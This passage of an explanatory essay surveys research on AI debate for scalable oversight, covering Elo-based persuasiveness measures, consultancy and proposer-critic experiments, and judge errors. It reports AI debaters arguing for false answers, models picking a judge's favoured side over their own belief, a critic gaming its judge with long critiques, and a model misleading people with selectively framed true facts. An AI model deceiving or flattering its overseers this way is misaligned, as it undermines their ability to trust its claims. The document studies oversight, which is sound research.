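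Suppose debaters A and B argue over the same 100 questions twice, swapping answers the second time. A wins 80 debates with the correct answers and 45 with the wrong ones, an advantage of 35 percentage points. B wins the rest, 55 with the correct answers and 20 with the wrong ones, so its advantage is also 35 points. The two advantages always match when there are only two debaters, because each win for one debater's correct answer is a loss for the other's wrong answer. An experimenter needs more than two debaters to find out whether some benefit more than others from having the correct answer.

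### Win rates and ratings

Khan and colleagues start with the win rate. Debater *D*₁ defends the first answer to each of *N* questions, *D*₂ defends the second, and judge *J* picks one:

*ω*₁(*D*₁, *D*₂, *J*) = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*J*(*qᵢ*, *a*ᵢ₁, *a*ᵢ₂) = *a*ᵢ₁].

Here *qᵢ* is a question and *a*ᵢ₁ and *a*ᵢ₂ are its two answers. The bracket is 1 if the judge picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. The debaters then swap answers, and the average of the two win rates measures *D*₁'s skill against *D*₂. In the example, A's average is 62.5%.

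The next step turns these averages into Elo ratings, a measure of skill that comes from chess. If the two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the predicted average win rate of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A debater's expected win rate depends only on the difference between its rating and its opponent's. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time, rising to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that best fitted the win rates they observed, with a basic version of Claude 2.1 fixed at zero. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so developers could rate debaters even on questions nobody knows how to answer.

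Measuring the advantage does require the correct answers. Each debater gets a rating *C* for debates in which it defends the correct answer and a rating *I* for those in which it defends the incorrect one. The predicted chance that debater 1 wins with the correct answer is then

*ω_C* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*I*₂ − *C*₁)/400)).

A debater's persuasive advantage, in Elo points, is its own *C* minus its own *I*.

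### The 2024 tournament

Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament of hidden-passage debates. The debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two generations of Claude. Some used best-of-*N*, in which the debater writes several arguments and a second model picks the one most likely to convince a judge. This second model couldn't read the passage, so it had to go by what would sound convincing to a judge who couldn't read it either. Other debaters revised a draft after reading a critic's comments.

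Each debater met four opponents of roughly similar strength. Every pair debated 291 questions and then swapped answers, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The models were more persuasive when they had the correct answer. Debaters with higher overall ratings were better at defending both correct and incorrect answers, but the improvement was greater for correct ones.

The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive. This also held when the judge was Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose preferences had played no part in choosing the arguments. These results were the first strong evidence from AI debaters that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

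Two copies of a model are equally skilled, so the judge's accuracy directly measures the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. AI judges were 76% accurate, so the same debater won 76% of its debates when it argued for the correct answer and 24% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference of 52 percentage points, or about 200 Elo points. Human judges were 88% accurate, so the win rates were 88% and 12%, a difference of 76 percentage points, or about 350 Elo points.

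The advantage can be much smaller with other questions and judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, but had no hidden story to quote from. The debate helped human judges, who were right 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. The debater with the correct answer therefore had an advantage of about 15 percentage points over its opponent, or 50 Elo points.

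Ratings also depend on who is judging. Khan and colleagues found that the debaters' ratings varied more when the AI judge was stronger. They also found that human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with the best one, as the tournament ratings would predict. But the two weaker debaters did about equally well with people, even though their ratings from AI judges were 139 points apart. Ratings fitted to an AI judge's verdicts may therefore be a poor guide to what persuades people.

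### Persuasion without an opponent

In a consultancy, the single consultant can become more persuasive both when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose it argues for the correct answer half the time, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then (80 + 50)/2 = 65%. If the consultant learns to write better and the figures rise to 85% and 65%, the judge rejects only 35% of the wrong answers, and accuracy falls to (85 + 35)/2 = 60%. If the consultant always convinced the judge, accuracy would be 50%.

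Khan and colleagues used best-of-*N* on consultants, choosing the most persuasive of several attempts. Consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that earlier training on human feedback had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, which left the wrong side more room to improve.

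For comparison, the table includes how often the judges were right without help. The last column shows how often debaters won with the correct answer minus how often they won with the wrong one, which is twice the difference between the accuracy and 50%.

| Judge and method | Judge's accuracy | Advantage of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges, unaided | 48% | no debater |
| AI judges, consultancy | 54% | 8 points |
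| AI judges, debate | 76% | 52 points |
| Human judges, unaided | 60% | no debater |
| Human judges, consultancy | 78% | 56 points |
| Human judges, debate | 88% | 76 points |

Debate is zero-sum, so both sides can't win more often at once, and if better writing helps them equally, the gains cancel out. This doesn't guarantee that the correct side will gain more. Best-of-*N* did help the correct debaters more, but if it had helped the wrong debaters more, as it helped the wrong consultants, the judge would have become less accurate in debates too. Best-of-*N* is also a mild form of optimisation, because it only chooses among finished arguments, and reinforcement learning could have a different effect.

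### When the wrong debater is more skilled

The correct answer may lose despite a persuasive advantage if the debater arguing against it is more skilled. Suppose arguing for the correct answer adds 100 Elo points to any debater's rating. If the debaters are equally skilled, the one with the correct answer wins 64% of the time. If the debater with the wrong answer is 150 points stronger before this bonus, the one with the correct answer is 50 points behind and wins about 43% of the time.

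The correct side wins more than half the time only if the advantage is larger than the skill gap it has to overcome. If the two debaters have different advantages, the average of the two must exceed the gap, provided each debater's overall rating is midway between its *C* and its *I*. The table gives the correct side's chance of winning for two sizes of advantage.

| Overall skill of the debater with the wrong answer | Advantage of 100 points | Advantage of 200 points |
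|---|---|---|
| 150 points weaker | 81% | 88% |
| Equal | 64% | 76% |
| 100 points stronger | 50% | 64% |
| 150 points stronger | 43% | 57% |
| 300 points stronger | 24% | 36% |

Gaps of this size are realistic. Khan and colleagues' best version of GPT-4-Turbo had an overall rating of 141, and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo had a rating of −60. If arguing for the correct answer added 100 points to a debater's rating, GPT-3.5-Turbo would win about 36% of the debates in which it was right and GPT-4-Turbo was wrong.

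The stronger debater may also be right more often, which helps the correct side win more often overall. For the unequal pair in the first section, A was right in 75% of the disagreements in which exactly one debater was right. If A is also 150 points more persuasive and the advantage of arguing for the correct answer is 100 points, A wins 81% of the disagreements in which it is right, and B wins 43% of those in which B is right. The correct side then wins about 71% overall, compared with 64% for equally skilled debaters. But a user who always trusted A would be right in 75% of these disagreements. The advantage would have to be nearly 140 points for the debate to match that.

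Two copies of the same model are equally skilled debaters, so any advantage above zero favours the correct side. A skill gap remains between the debaters and the judge. Elasky and colleagues describe earlier experiments with four kinds of oversight game, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given Elo gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw. In all four games, the success rate fell as that system became stronger.

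All these predictions use a single number for skill. That number is an average across questions, and on some of them the wrong answer may be easier to defend.

### Arguing for what the model believes

Khan and colleagues knew which answers were correct but didn't record which ones the debaters believed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) focus on what debaters believe. They argue that a debater is lying only if it believes the answer it defends is false. To study this, they used questions without an agreed correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

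Four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered each of 300 questions five times, and the researchers took a model's most common response as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept only the 145 on which all four models were consistent. Each model debated every other on both sides of each question, with the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

Carro and colleagues calculated Elo ratings as Khan and colleagues had, but separated the debates by belief instead of correctness. All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed. When the two sides took turns, o3 was the strongest debater and Gemini one of the two weakest, but each model's rating was only fairly slightly higher when it defended what it believed than when it didn't. So the advantage of belief did not simply grow with overall skill, as the advantage of the correct answer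 had in the 2024 tournament.

The researchers conclude that their results support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own beliefs could also explain the results. When the debaters wrote at the same time, the judge picked the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing and whatever they wrote. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's beliefs mattered a great deal. Developers train chatbots towards many of the same moral views, so a debater that defended its own belief was probably often defending the judge's as well, and could win more often without arguing any better.

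A second test gives this explanation some support. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief on a question, but wasn't told what the model believed. GPT-5 more often preferred the argument against the model's belief, and rated these arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. It also rated them as slightly more aggressive. The models therefore lost more debates when they argued against their beliefs, even though their arguments for that side were rated better.

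Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments, which can look better. They take this idea from research on people and say it is unclear how far it applies to AI. A model might also have to argue better for a position if the judge started out opposed to it, and still lose. The comparison can't settle the matter, because the model that rated the arguments was not the judge and may have had different preferences.

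The experiment also tested which side a model picks when its goal is to win. The researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's belief and asked which side it would defend. The models often chose the judge's side. Without the description, they rarely gave up their own. A debater that knows its judge's views may therefore defend an answer because the judge will like it, even if the debater believes the other answer.

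### The sincere but mistaken debater

Carro and colleagues point out that a debater convinced of a wrong answer may argue as well as its opponent. This is a serious problem for debate, because when two models choose their own answers and disagree, both will often believe what they say.

The 2024 tournament could not test this case. GPT-4-Turbo was right on 92.5% of the questions when it could read the story, so it could probably tell, in most cases, when the experimenter gave it a wrong answer to defend. Its advantage when defending correct answers could have come from better evidence in the story, or from a tendency to write more convincingly when the argument matches its own conclusion. Training might also have made it reluctant to defend something false.

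Whether the correct side's advantage comes from being right or from believing its answer affects how well assigned debates predict results in use. Suppose, for example, that being right adds 30 Elo points and believing the answer one defends adds 70. In an assigned debate between equally skilled debaters who both know the right answer, only the correct side gets these points, so it leads by 100 and wins 64% of the time. When debaters choose their own answers, as they would in use, and both are sincere, each gets the 70 points for belief. The correct side then leads by only 30 and wins 54% of the time. Testing only assigned debates would therefore overestimate its win rate in use by 10 percentage points.

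Arguing for the correct answer may give a debater only a small advantage, since judges in Kenton and colleagues' open consultancies were about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. But those advisers had no opponent to point out their mistakes.

Human persuaders provide a more direct comparison. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, who was either a language model or another participant. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. Human advisers had answered the same questions beforehand, so the researchers knew which answers they had believed.

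In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the listener. Human advisers changed the listener's mind 65% of the time when their answer was true and 33% when it was false. Whether they had originally believed it made almost no difference overall (50% against 48%). But the overall figures hide a difference between true and false answers:

| | Adviser's answer was true | Adviser's answer was false |
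|---|---|---|
| Adviser had originally chosen it | 56% | 43% |
| Adviser had originally chosen the other one | 74% | 26% |

Advisers who sincerely believed a wrong answer (top right) succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 26% for those who had known the right answer and had to argue against it (bottom right). So belief helped people defend a false answer. Among people who argued for what they had believed, being right added only 13 percentage points. The gap between the top left and the bottom right is 30 points, and this comparison is the closest to an assigned debate between two well-informed debaters.

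The most successful advisers defended the correct answer to a question they had originally got wrong. Because there were only two options, they must have first chosen the same wrong answer as the listener, which may have helped them see what needed explaining. There were only 123 of these conversations across the four groups, so the exact figures are uncertain. The advisers also had no opponent, and in a debate an opponent might expose a sincere mistake that a listener misses.

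Sincerely held wrong answers can also spread among judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, some panels of similar judges discussed a debate before voting. Outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, even when those who were right had been more confident. In more varied panels, the pattern reversed.

### What the judge already knows

Language models also persuaded people of true answers more often than false ones, but the difference was smaller. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from four experiments. In these conversations, the model disagreed with the listener, and its record of earlier advice couldn't explain the difference. The models persuaded listeners of true answers 81% of the time and of false answers 71% of the time.

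Nearly all of this advantage came from listeners who were already confident. The researchers estimate that arguing for the correct answer made the model only about one percentage point more likely to persuade someone who was 50% confident in their first answer, but about 17 points more likely to persuade someone who was 90% confident. Listeners who were confident and right were hard to talk out of their answer, while those who were confident and wrong were only a little harder to persuade than unsure listeners.

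That is discouraging for scalable oversight, because the judge will often know too little to be confident. The hidden-passage debates are more encouraging, because the correct answer had a large advantage even though AI judges did no better than chance on their own. The opponent and the checked quotations seem to have made up for much of what the judges didn't know. The two studies used different models and questions, so comparing them can't show how much the opponent and the quotations each contributed.

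Jones and colleagues also found signs that the advantage comes from the arguments and not just the answers. In one experiment, some participants received only a message naming an answer as correct. In the first four trials, participants who got no feedback followed 25% of true hints and 32% of false ones when the hint disagreed with them. In full conversations, the model persuaded participants 81% of the time when it defended true answers and 48% when it defended false ones. Each participant's adviser was always right or always wrong in these trials, so its earlier advice may have influenced the result. But in the final conversation, when all advisers defended a false answer, those with a good record did no better than those with a bad one.

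Being assigned the correct answer also helps a debater only if it knows enough to explain why that answer is correct. Khan and colleagues tried debate on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions of which GPT-4 answered less than 40% correctly. They had the impression that the debaters knew too little to build a persuasive case for either answer.

### How much comes from honesty training

Models sometimes concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that on many standard tests, the debater with the wrong answer would admit defeat or point out mistakes in its own solution, often enough to affect which questions they chose. The science-fiction stories worked better because they contained passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. Even with the stories, one small change to a consultant's instructions led to concessions on a further 3% of the questions.

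If the wrong debater always conceded, the judge would always be right, but this would not help with a model that was willing to lie or had made a sincere mistake. Khan and colleagues therefore warn against choosing debaters by the judge's accuracy. They recommend using the overall Elo rating instead, because a debater's rating falls when it concedes. They tested only models that tended to be honest, so they leave open whether debate would work with deceptive ones.

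In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, language models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. Nearly half of the concessions concerned one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Models that had to argue that the starter reaches half of its tenth-day size on day 5, when the right answer is day 9, conceded in 54% of those conversations. For 11 of the 30 questions, no model conceded.

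In the sourdough example, it is hard to tell whether the model conceded because its training discouraged false statements or because nobody could defend day 5 for long without contradicting themselves. Concessions explain only part of the advantage in the combined results. Without them, the advantage was smaller and just short of statistically significant. In the last experiment, GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, and it persuaded listeners of true answers 78% of the time and of false ones 63%. That difference also fell just short of statistical significance.

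*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a similar mixture of reluctance and weaker arguments. A model agreed to argue against conspiracy theories in 99.5% of cases but refused to argue for them in 14.8%. Even in conversations unaffected by refusal, arguing for a conspiracy changed beliefs by about three points less than arguing against one, though the uncertainty range for that difference extends almost to zero.

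The researchers also instructed the model to give only accurate information while it argued for a conspiracy. This made it less persuasive, but people's belief in the conspiracies still increased. The model picked suggestive facts, left out their context and combined true statements to imply something false. Facts used this way are similar to the distracting evidence in Kovařík and Carey's feature debates. Requiring each statement to be accurate therefore reduces the advantage of a false conclusion but does not remove it.

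## Whether the correct side can give reasons the judge can check

A debater may argue well for the right answer and still have no reasons the judge can check. In an example from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), two people argue about the main concern of an alien ship in a science-fiction story. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quote the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One side argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, and the other replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

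That reply would settle the question, but no quotation can prove that a story leaves something out. A judge with the full text could search it in seconds, so the reply would be sufficient justification. It isn't sufficient for a judge who sees only what the debaters quote, because that judge has to decide whom to believe.

### Arguments and quotations

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) first tested a single argument for each answer in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. People who knew a passage wrote an argument for the right answer and an argument for a wrong one, and judges who could only skim the passage read both before choosing. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, but the extracts from the passage that came with them did.

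The alien-ship debate comes from the follow-up, which added counter-arguments. Professional writers wrote them and earned a bonus when a judge chose their side. The judges were the best 16 of 32 people in a trial, and they had up to five minutes with the passage for each decision. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% when they had only the passage and the extracts. They chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7% when they had also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference is too small to show that the arguments made judges less accurate, but there is no sign that they helped.

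The judges gained nothing from the arguments, and poor writing doesn't explain why. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and gave higher marks to those for the right answer. The judges could already look up whatever they had time to check, and the arguments probably gave them little else they could verify.

Khan and colleagues later tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately in their hidden-passage debates. AI judges were most accurate when the debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Free text gave the wrong side room to lie. The main experiments used both quotations and arguments because people find that more natural to read. Human judges seem to have noticed that quotations were more reliable, since 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said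 they relied mostly on them.

This fits poorly with the idea that debate works because each side exposes the other's mistakes. Extra rounds didn't help in these debates either. Kenton and colleagues suspect that on such questions a debater may gain nothing by pointing out flaws in an opponent's argument.

### What an unanswered claim is worth

Michael and colleagues found the clearest benefit from having an opponent, in the all-human experiment where debate beat consultancy. Their judges never saw the story, unlike the judges in the two earlier experiments.

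On average, the debates revealed 3.5% of a story and lasted 2.7 rounds, while the consultancies revealed 5.8% and lasted four. The judges did better in the debates even though they saw less of the text. The researchers' explanation is that when an opponent who has read the story can't refute a claim, the judge has some reason to believe it even without a quotation. A single adviser's claims aren't tested this way, so the adviser has to keep quoting.

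This gives the honest side of the alien-ship debate a way to win. It can say that the story never mentions bounty hunters and challenge the opponent to quote a line that does. If the opponent quotes nothing, the judge has evidence that no such line exists, without having to read the story. As in the black-swan debate, though, this inference depends on how likely the opponent would be to find and quote such a line if there were one.

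The benefit disappeared when the same experiment used two copies of GPT-4 as the debaters. Human judges were right 78% of the time after an AI debate and 80% after an AI consultancy. Human debaters showed the judge about 360 characters of new quotation per round, while GPT-4 showed about 130. More than a third of what GPT-4 quoted in debates was material it had already used.

### Why the correct side lost

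Both teams read through the debates that their human judges had got wrong and recorded the causes. A debate can have more than one.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct side made poor use of the evidence | 46% | 67% |
| The correct side didn't properly answer its opponent | 21% | 26% |
| The judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
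| The right answer takes large inferences beyond the text | 4% | 14% |
| Quotations can't easily show the right answer | no such category | 26% |

In most of the AI debates in the table, a justification probably existed, but the correct debater didn't find it. Khan and colleagues report that the story often contained a line that clearly showed the right answer or disproved something the opponent had said, but the debater quoted something else or repeated a line from an earlier round. More capable debaters should lose fewer debates this way.

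More skill won't help debaters as much with the cases in the last row, because they can't quote a line that isn't in the text. These cases were rare, at about three in every hundred debates (26% of the 12% that the judges got wrong). But the researchers had kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Nobody can filter questions about public policy or new science this way, so the right answer to those will probably be hard to demonstrate far more often.

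Even the good results depended on the software that marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right. The opponent would object, but the judge would have no way to tell which version was real. They expect debates in other fields to need their own kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They also point out that a model may know things from its training that it can't easily cite and no tool can easily verify. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing much stronger systems will have anything as convenient as a quotation checker.

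### When the judge can see everything

In the 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues compared questions about a text hidden from the judge with questions in mathematics, programming, logic and science where the judge had the same information as the debaters. They assigned each debater an answer to defend, used Gemini 1.5 Pro for both debaters and tested four judges. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy answering alone, without the hidden text.

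| Judge | Debaters have a text the judge can't see | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

When the debaters can read text that is hidden from the judge, the correct side can easily pass on evidence from it. When nothing is hidden, the correct side has to offer reasoning that the judge can follow. Gemma 7B may have been too weak a judge to learn much from either kind of debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro could already reason as well as the debaters, so they had little to teach it. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are therefore the fairest test. On questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no clear difference.

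The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Half were logic puzzles, which list facts such as "Fae is a cat" and ask whether a conclusion follows from them. The wrong answer is a copy of the right chain of reasoning with some statements reversed. Checking such a chain requires no outside knowledge, and each step is short. Yet in 11 of the 12 debates, the judge chose the wrong answer because of its own logical error, often after the debater defending the right answer had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument.

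It is hard to say which condition failed here. A careful person would find the losing debater's explanation sufficient, but perhaps this judge couldn't reliably check even a short chain of logic.

The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the winning debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In one, the judge could not have found the right answer without outside information, whatever the debaters had said.

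### A critic with a specific objection

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported much better results for judges who could see the whole problem. They used a proposer-critic debate:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it, decides whether to agree or disagree, and gives its reasons. It can't change its position later.
3. Both write two further rounds of argument, each without seeing the other's current statement.
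4. The judge reads everything and decides whether the solution is right.

The baseline was open consultancy, so neither set-up made a model defend an answer it thought was wrong. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires a model to work out an abstract rule and produce a grid that exactly matches a hidden one.

Accuracy can be misleading here, because most of the solutions are right and a judge who approves everything will look fairly good. The researchers therefore scored the judges by macro-F1. For the verdict "right", the F1 score is

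2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*),

where *h* is the number of right solutions the judge approves, *f* the number of wrong ones it approves and *m* the number of right ones it rejects. The same formula gives a score for the verdict "wrong", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 608 of 1,000 solutions are right and the judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 score is 0.756 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

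The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, in points out of 100. The last two columns show the share of the judges' correct verdicts, among those reviewed, in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Each solves alone | Gain from the critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
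| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63% and 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61% and 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the gains across the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points. In those pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic pointed the judges to something specific, such as an input that breaks the program or a part of the grid that doesn't fit the rule.

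Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it offers what they call a usable advantage. The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the problem and solution alone. The judge must also treat the critic's objection as a claim to check, not just as testimony. The two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit met neither condition.

Every debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems scored between 76% and 91% as checkers. This doesn't explain why some pairs benefited, because it was just as true of the pairs that didn't, and a critic can find checking easy without knowing anything that the judge doesn't.

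The researchers tested only five pairs, so they present this condition as a hypothesis. Both parts of the condition held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when a good critic meets a judge who won't check. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so some other difference in ability could explain the result.

The rebuttals made little difference. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement, the scores in the successful pairs were about the same, and between 94% and 99% of the verdicts didn't change. On the code problems, a second adviser defending its own solution didn't work as well as the critic. So the benefit seems to come from a single independent check, at least when the aim is to label an answer. The rebuttals might still matter in training, which the experiment didn't test.

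In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques because the critic had begun to win with long ones that the judge favored for their detail. They tested limits of up to 150 words and note that such limits also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error in enough depth. For example, explaining why a proof fails may take much more space than giving an input that crashes a program, which fits in one line.

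### Checking or copying

A judge can improve by checking the critic's objections or by copying a critic that is usually right. In the three successful pairs, the judges scored within three points of the critic, a result that copying would also produce.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account of the same project, reports that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The drop was also large for the smaller Qwen pair and for gpt-oss. Some of the drop must come from the questions, since a critic makes its mistakes on harder ones. The judge and critic also came from the same family of models and may share blind spots. But the researchers think the judges were probably accepting the critic's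 verdict without properly checking it much of the time, even though the instructions told them to verify the solution for themselves.

This matters for safety because copying the critic works only while the critic is honest. If the critic gained by misleading the judge, a judge who copied it would be easy to fool.

The later account also adds mathematics, and the critic helped in five of the eight combinations of models and subject. In one of the five, gpt-oss in mathematics, macro-F1 rose from 0.682 in consultancy to 0.746 in debate, but a judge who saw only the solution scored 0.750. The proposer's one-sided defence had lowered the judge's score, and the critic only reversed most of the loss.

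A researcher who had worked on earlier zero-sum debates objected, in a comment on the post, that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the set-up sounds like "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are collaborative and plan to test both these and zero-sum debates in training. No debater was trying to defend a false answer against an honest opponent, so the experiment shows whether a judge can use a good objection but not whether the correct side would beat an opponent determined to lie.

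The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favours debate. If half the solutions are right, a judge who randomly calls 50% of them right scores 0.50, while one who randomly calls 90% of them right scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more likely to agree, so it could score worse for this reason alone. The researchers replied that this effect accounted for about one of the 14 points for the larger Qwen pair on code. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for that pair and about 11 for each of the puzzle pairs.

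The results also depend on the models. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results with smaller models. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, and showing the judge only the solutions, without arguments, usually worked at least as well. The judge could declare both debaters wrong but rarely did. On programming problems where both GPT-5-mini debaters had failed, a GPT-5-nano judge gave the right verdict 62% of the time after two separate consultancies and 11% of the time after a debate. Each debater had a reply to the other's objections, and the judge seems to have concluded that one of them must be right.

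### When the judge can check only a few claims

A small experiment in 2026 found that being able to check facts does not always help the correct side. The debates were about three invented continents, each with a page of history and politics that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The judge could ask a separate model that had the page a limited number of questions about whether the text supported a particular statement. This fact-checker could answer yes, no or not addressed. The larger judge was the same model as the debaters, Llama 3.3 70B, and the smaller one had 8 billion parameters.

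| Statements the judge could check | Accuracy of the larger judge | Accuracy of the smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 91.2% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 90.6% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| 20 | 100% (only 39 debates) | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. In most of the larger judge's new mistakes, the fact-checker had rejected something that was true or nearly true. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The text said that the government had paid and didn't mention disputes, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

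The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, found that the text supported it, and concluded that this debater was right in general. A confirmed fact helps the judge only if the answer depends on it. A judge with only one or two checks also has to identify which statement matters to the answer, and a judge with so little knowledge of the subject may be unable to.

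A better fact-checker could solve the first of these problems. The larger judge was also right 98% of the time before it checked anything, so checking could hardly improve its accuracy. That high starting accuracy suggests that the dishonest debater wasn't very convincing. A few checks might help more against a more convincing one.

### A counterexample and a judgement

Suppose a proposer writes a program to find the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list, where a run must contain at least one number. The critic says the program fails when every number is negative, and offers the list −3, −1, −2. The judge runs the program on this list and gets 0. The list has only six runs, with sums of −3, −1, −2, −4, −3 and −6, so the right result is −1. The judge can therefore tell that the program is wrong without understanding how it works or trusting the critic.

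The proposer might reply that an empty run has a sum of 0. The judge can then reread the problem, find the words "at least one number", and reject the reply. If the program had been correct, a critic who called it faulty would have had to name an input, and the judge would have seen the program pass on it. The correct side can therefore win whether it attacks or defends. It loses only if the program is faulty and the critic can't find an input that breaks it.

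Suppose a laboratory can run only one of two experiments, and two AI systems disagree about which is more likely to produce a useful result. System A prefers the first because it has learned from thousands of past projects that proposals like the second tend to fail, and it can name ten that did. The judge can confirm that those ten failed, but can't check whether they resemble the second experiment in the way that matters, or whether A left out similar proposals that succeeded. System B names ten successes, and the judge still can't tell which system is right.

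Parts of such a dispute may still depend on something the judge can check. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could point to a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, but they haven't tested this. If A's reason is only a learned pattern, there may be nothing like this for the judge to check. Running the first experiment wouldn't settle the dispute either, because a good bet can still fail.

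The judge could instead test both systems on old projects whose results it knows and they don't. Suppose A picks the better of two projects 70% of the time and B 60%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, A is right about 61% of the time (0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18)). A judge who can't assess their arguments should then always side with A, so B will lose even in the 39% of disagreements where it is right, however good its reasons are.

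## How the judge's beliefs and errors change the outcome

The last condition for a successful debate is that the judge moves towards the better-justified answer. A judge who has seen good reasons for the correct answer may still pick the wrong answer because they misread an argument, prefer the longer argument, or trust a belief they held before the debate. The harm from these mistakes depends on whether they are random or systematic.

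Random errors differ from judge to judge (one misses a key sentence, another misreads a number), so a majority vote corrects most of them. Systematic errors, such as accepting a common misconception, are those that most judges make in the same situation, so a vote doesn't correct them.

Suppose that in an ordinary debate, each judge has an 80% chance of picking the correct side, independently of the others. Some debates contain an argument that exploits a common misconception, and in those, that chance is only 30% for each judge.

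| Share of debates with the misleading argument | One judge is right | A majority of seven is right | A majority of a very large jury is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 97% | 100% |
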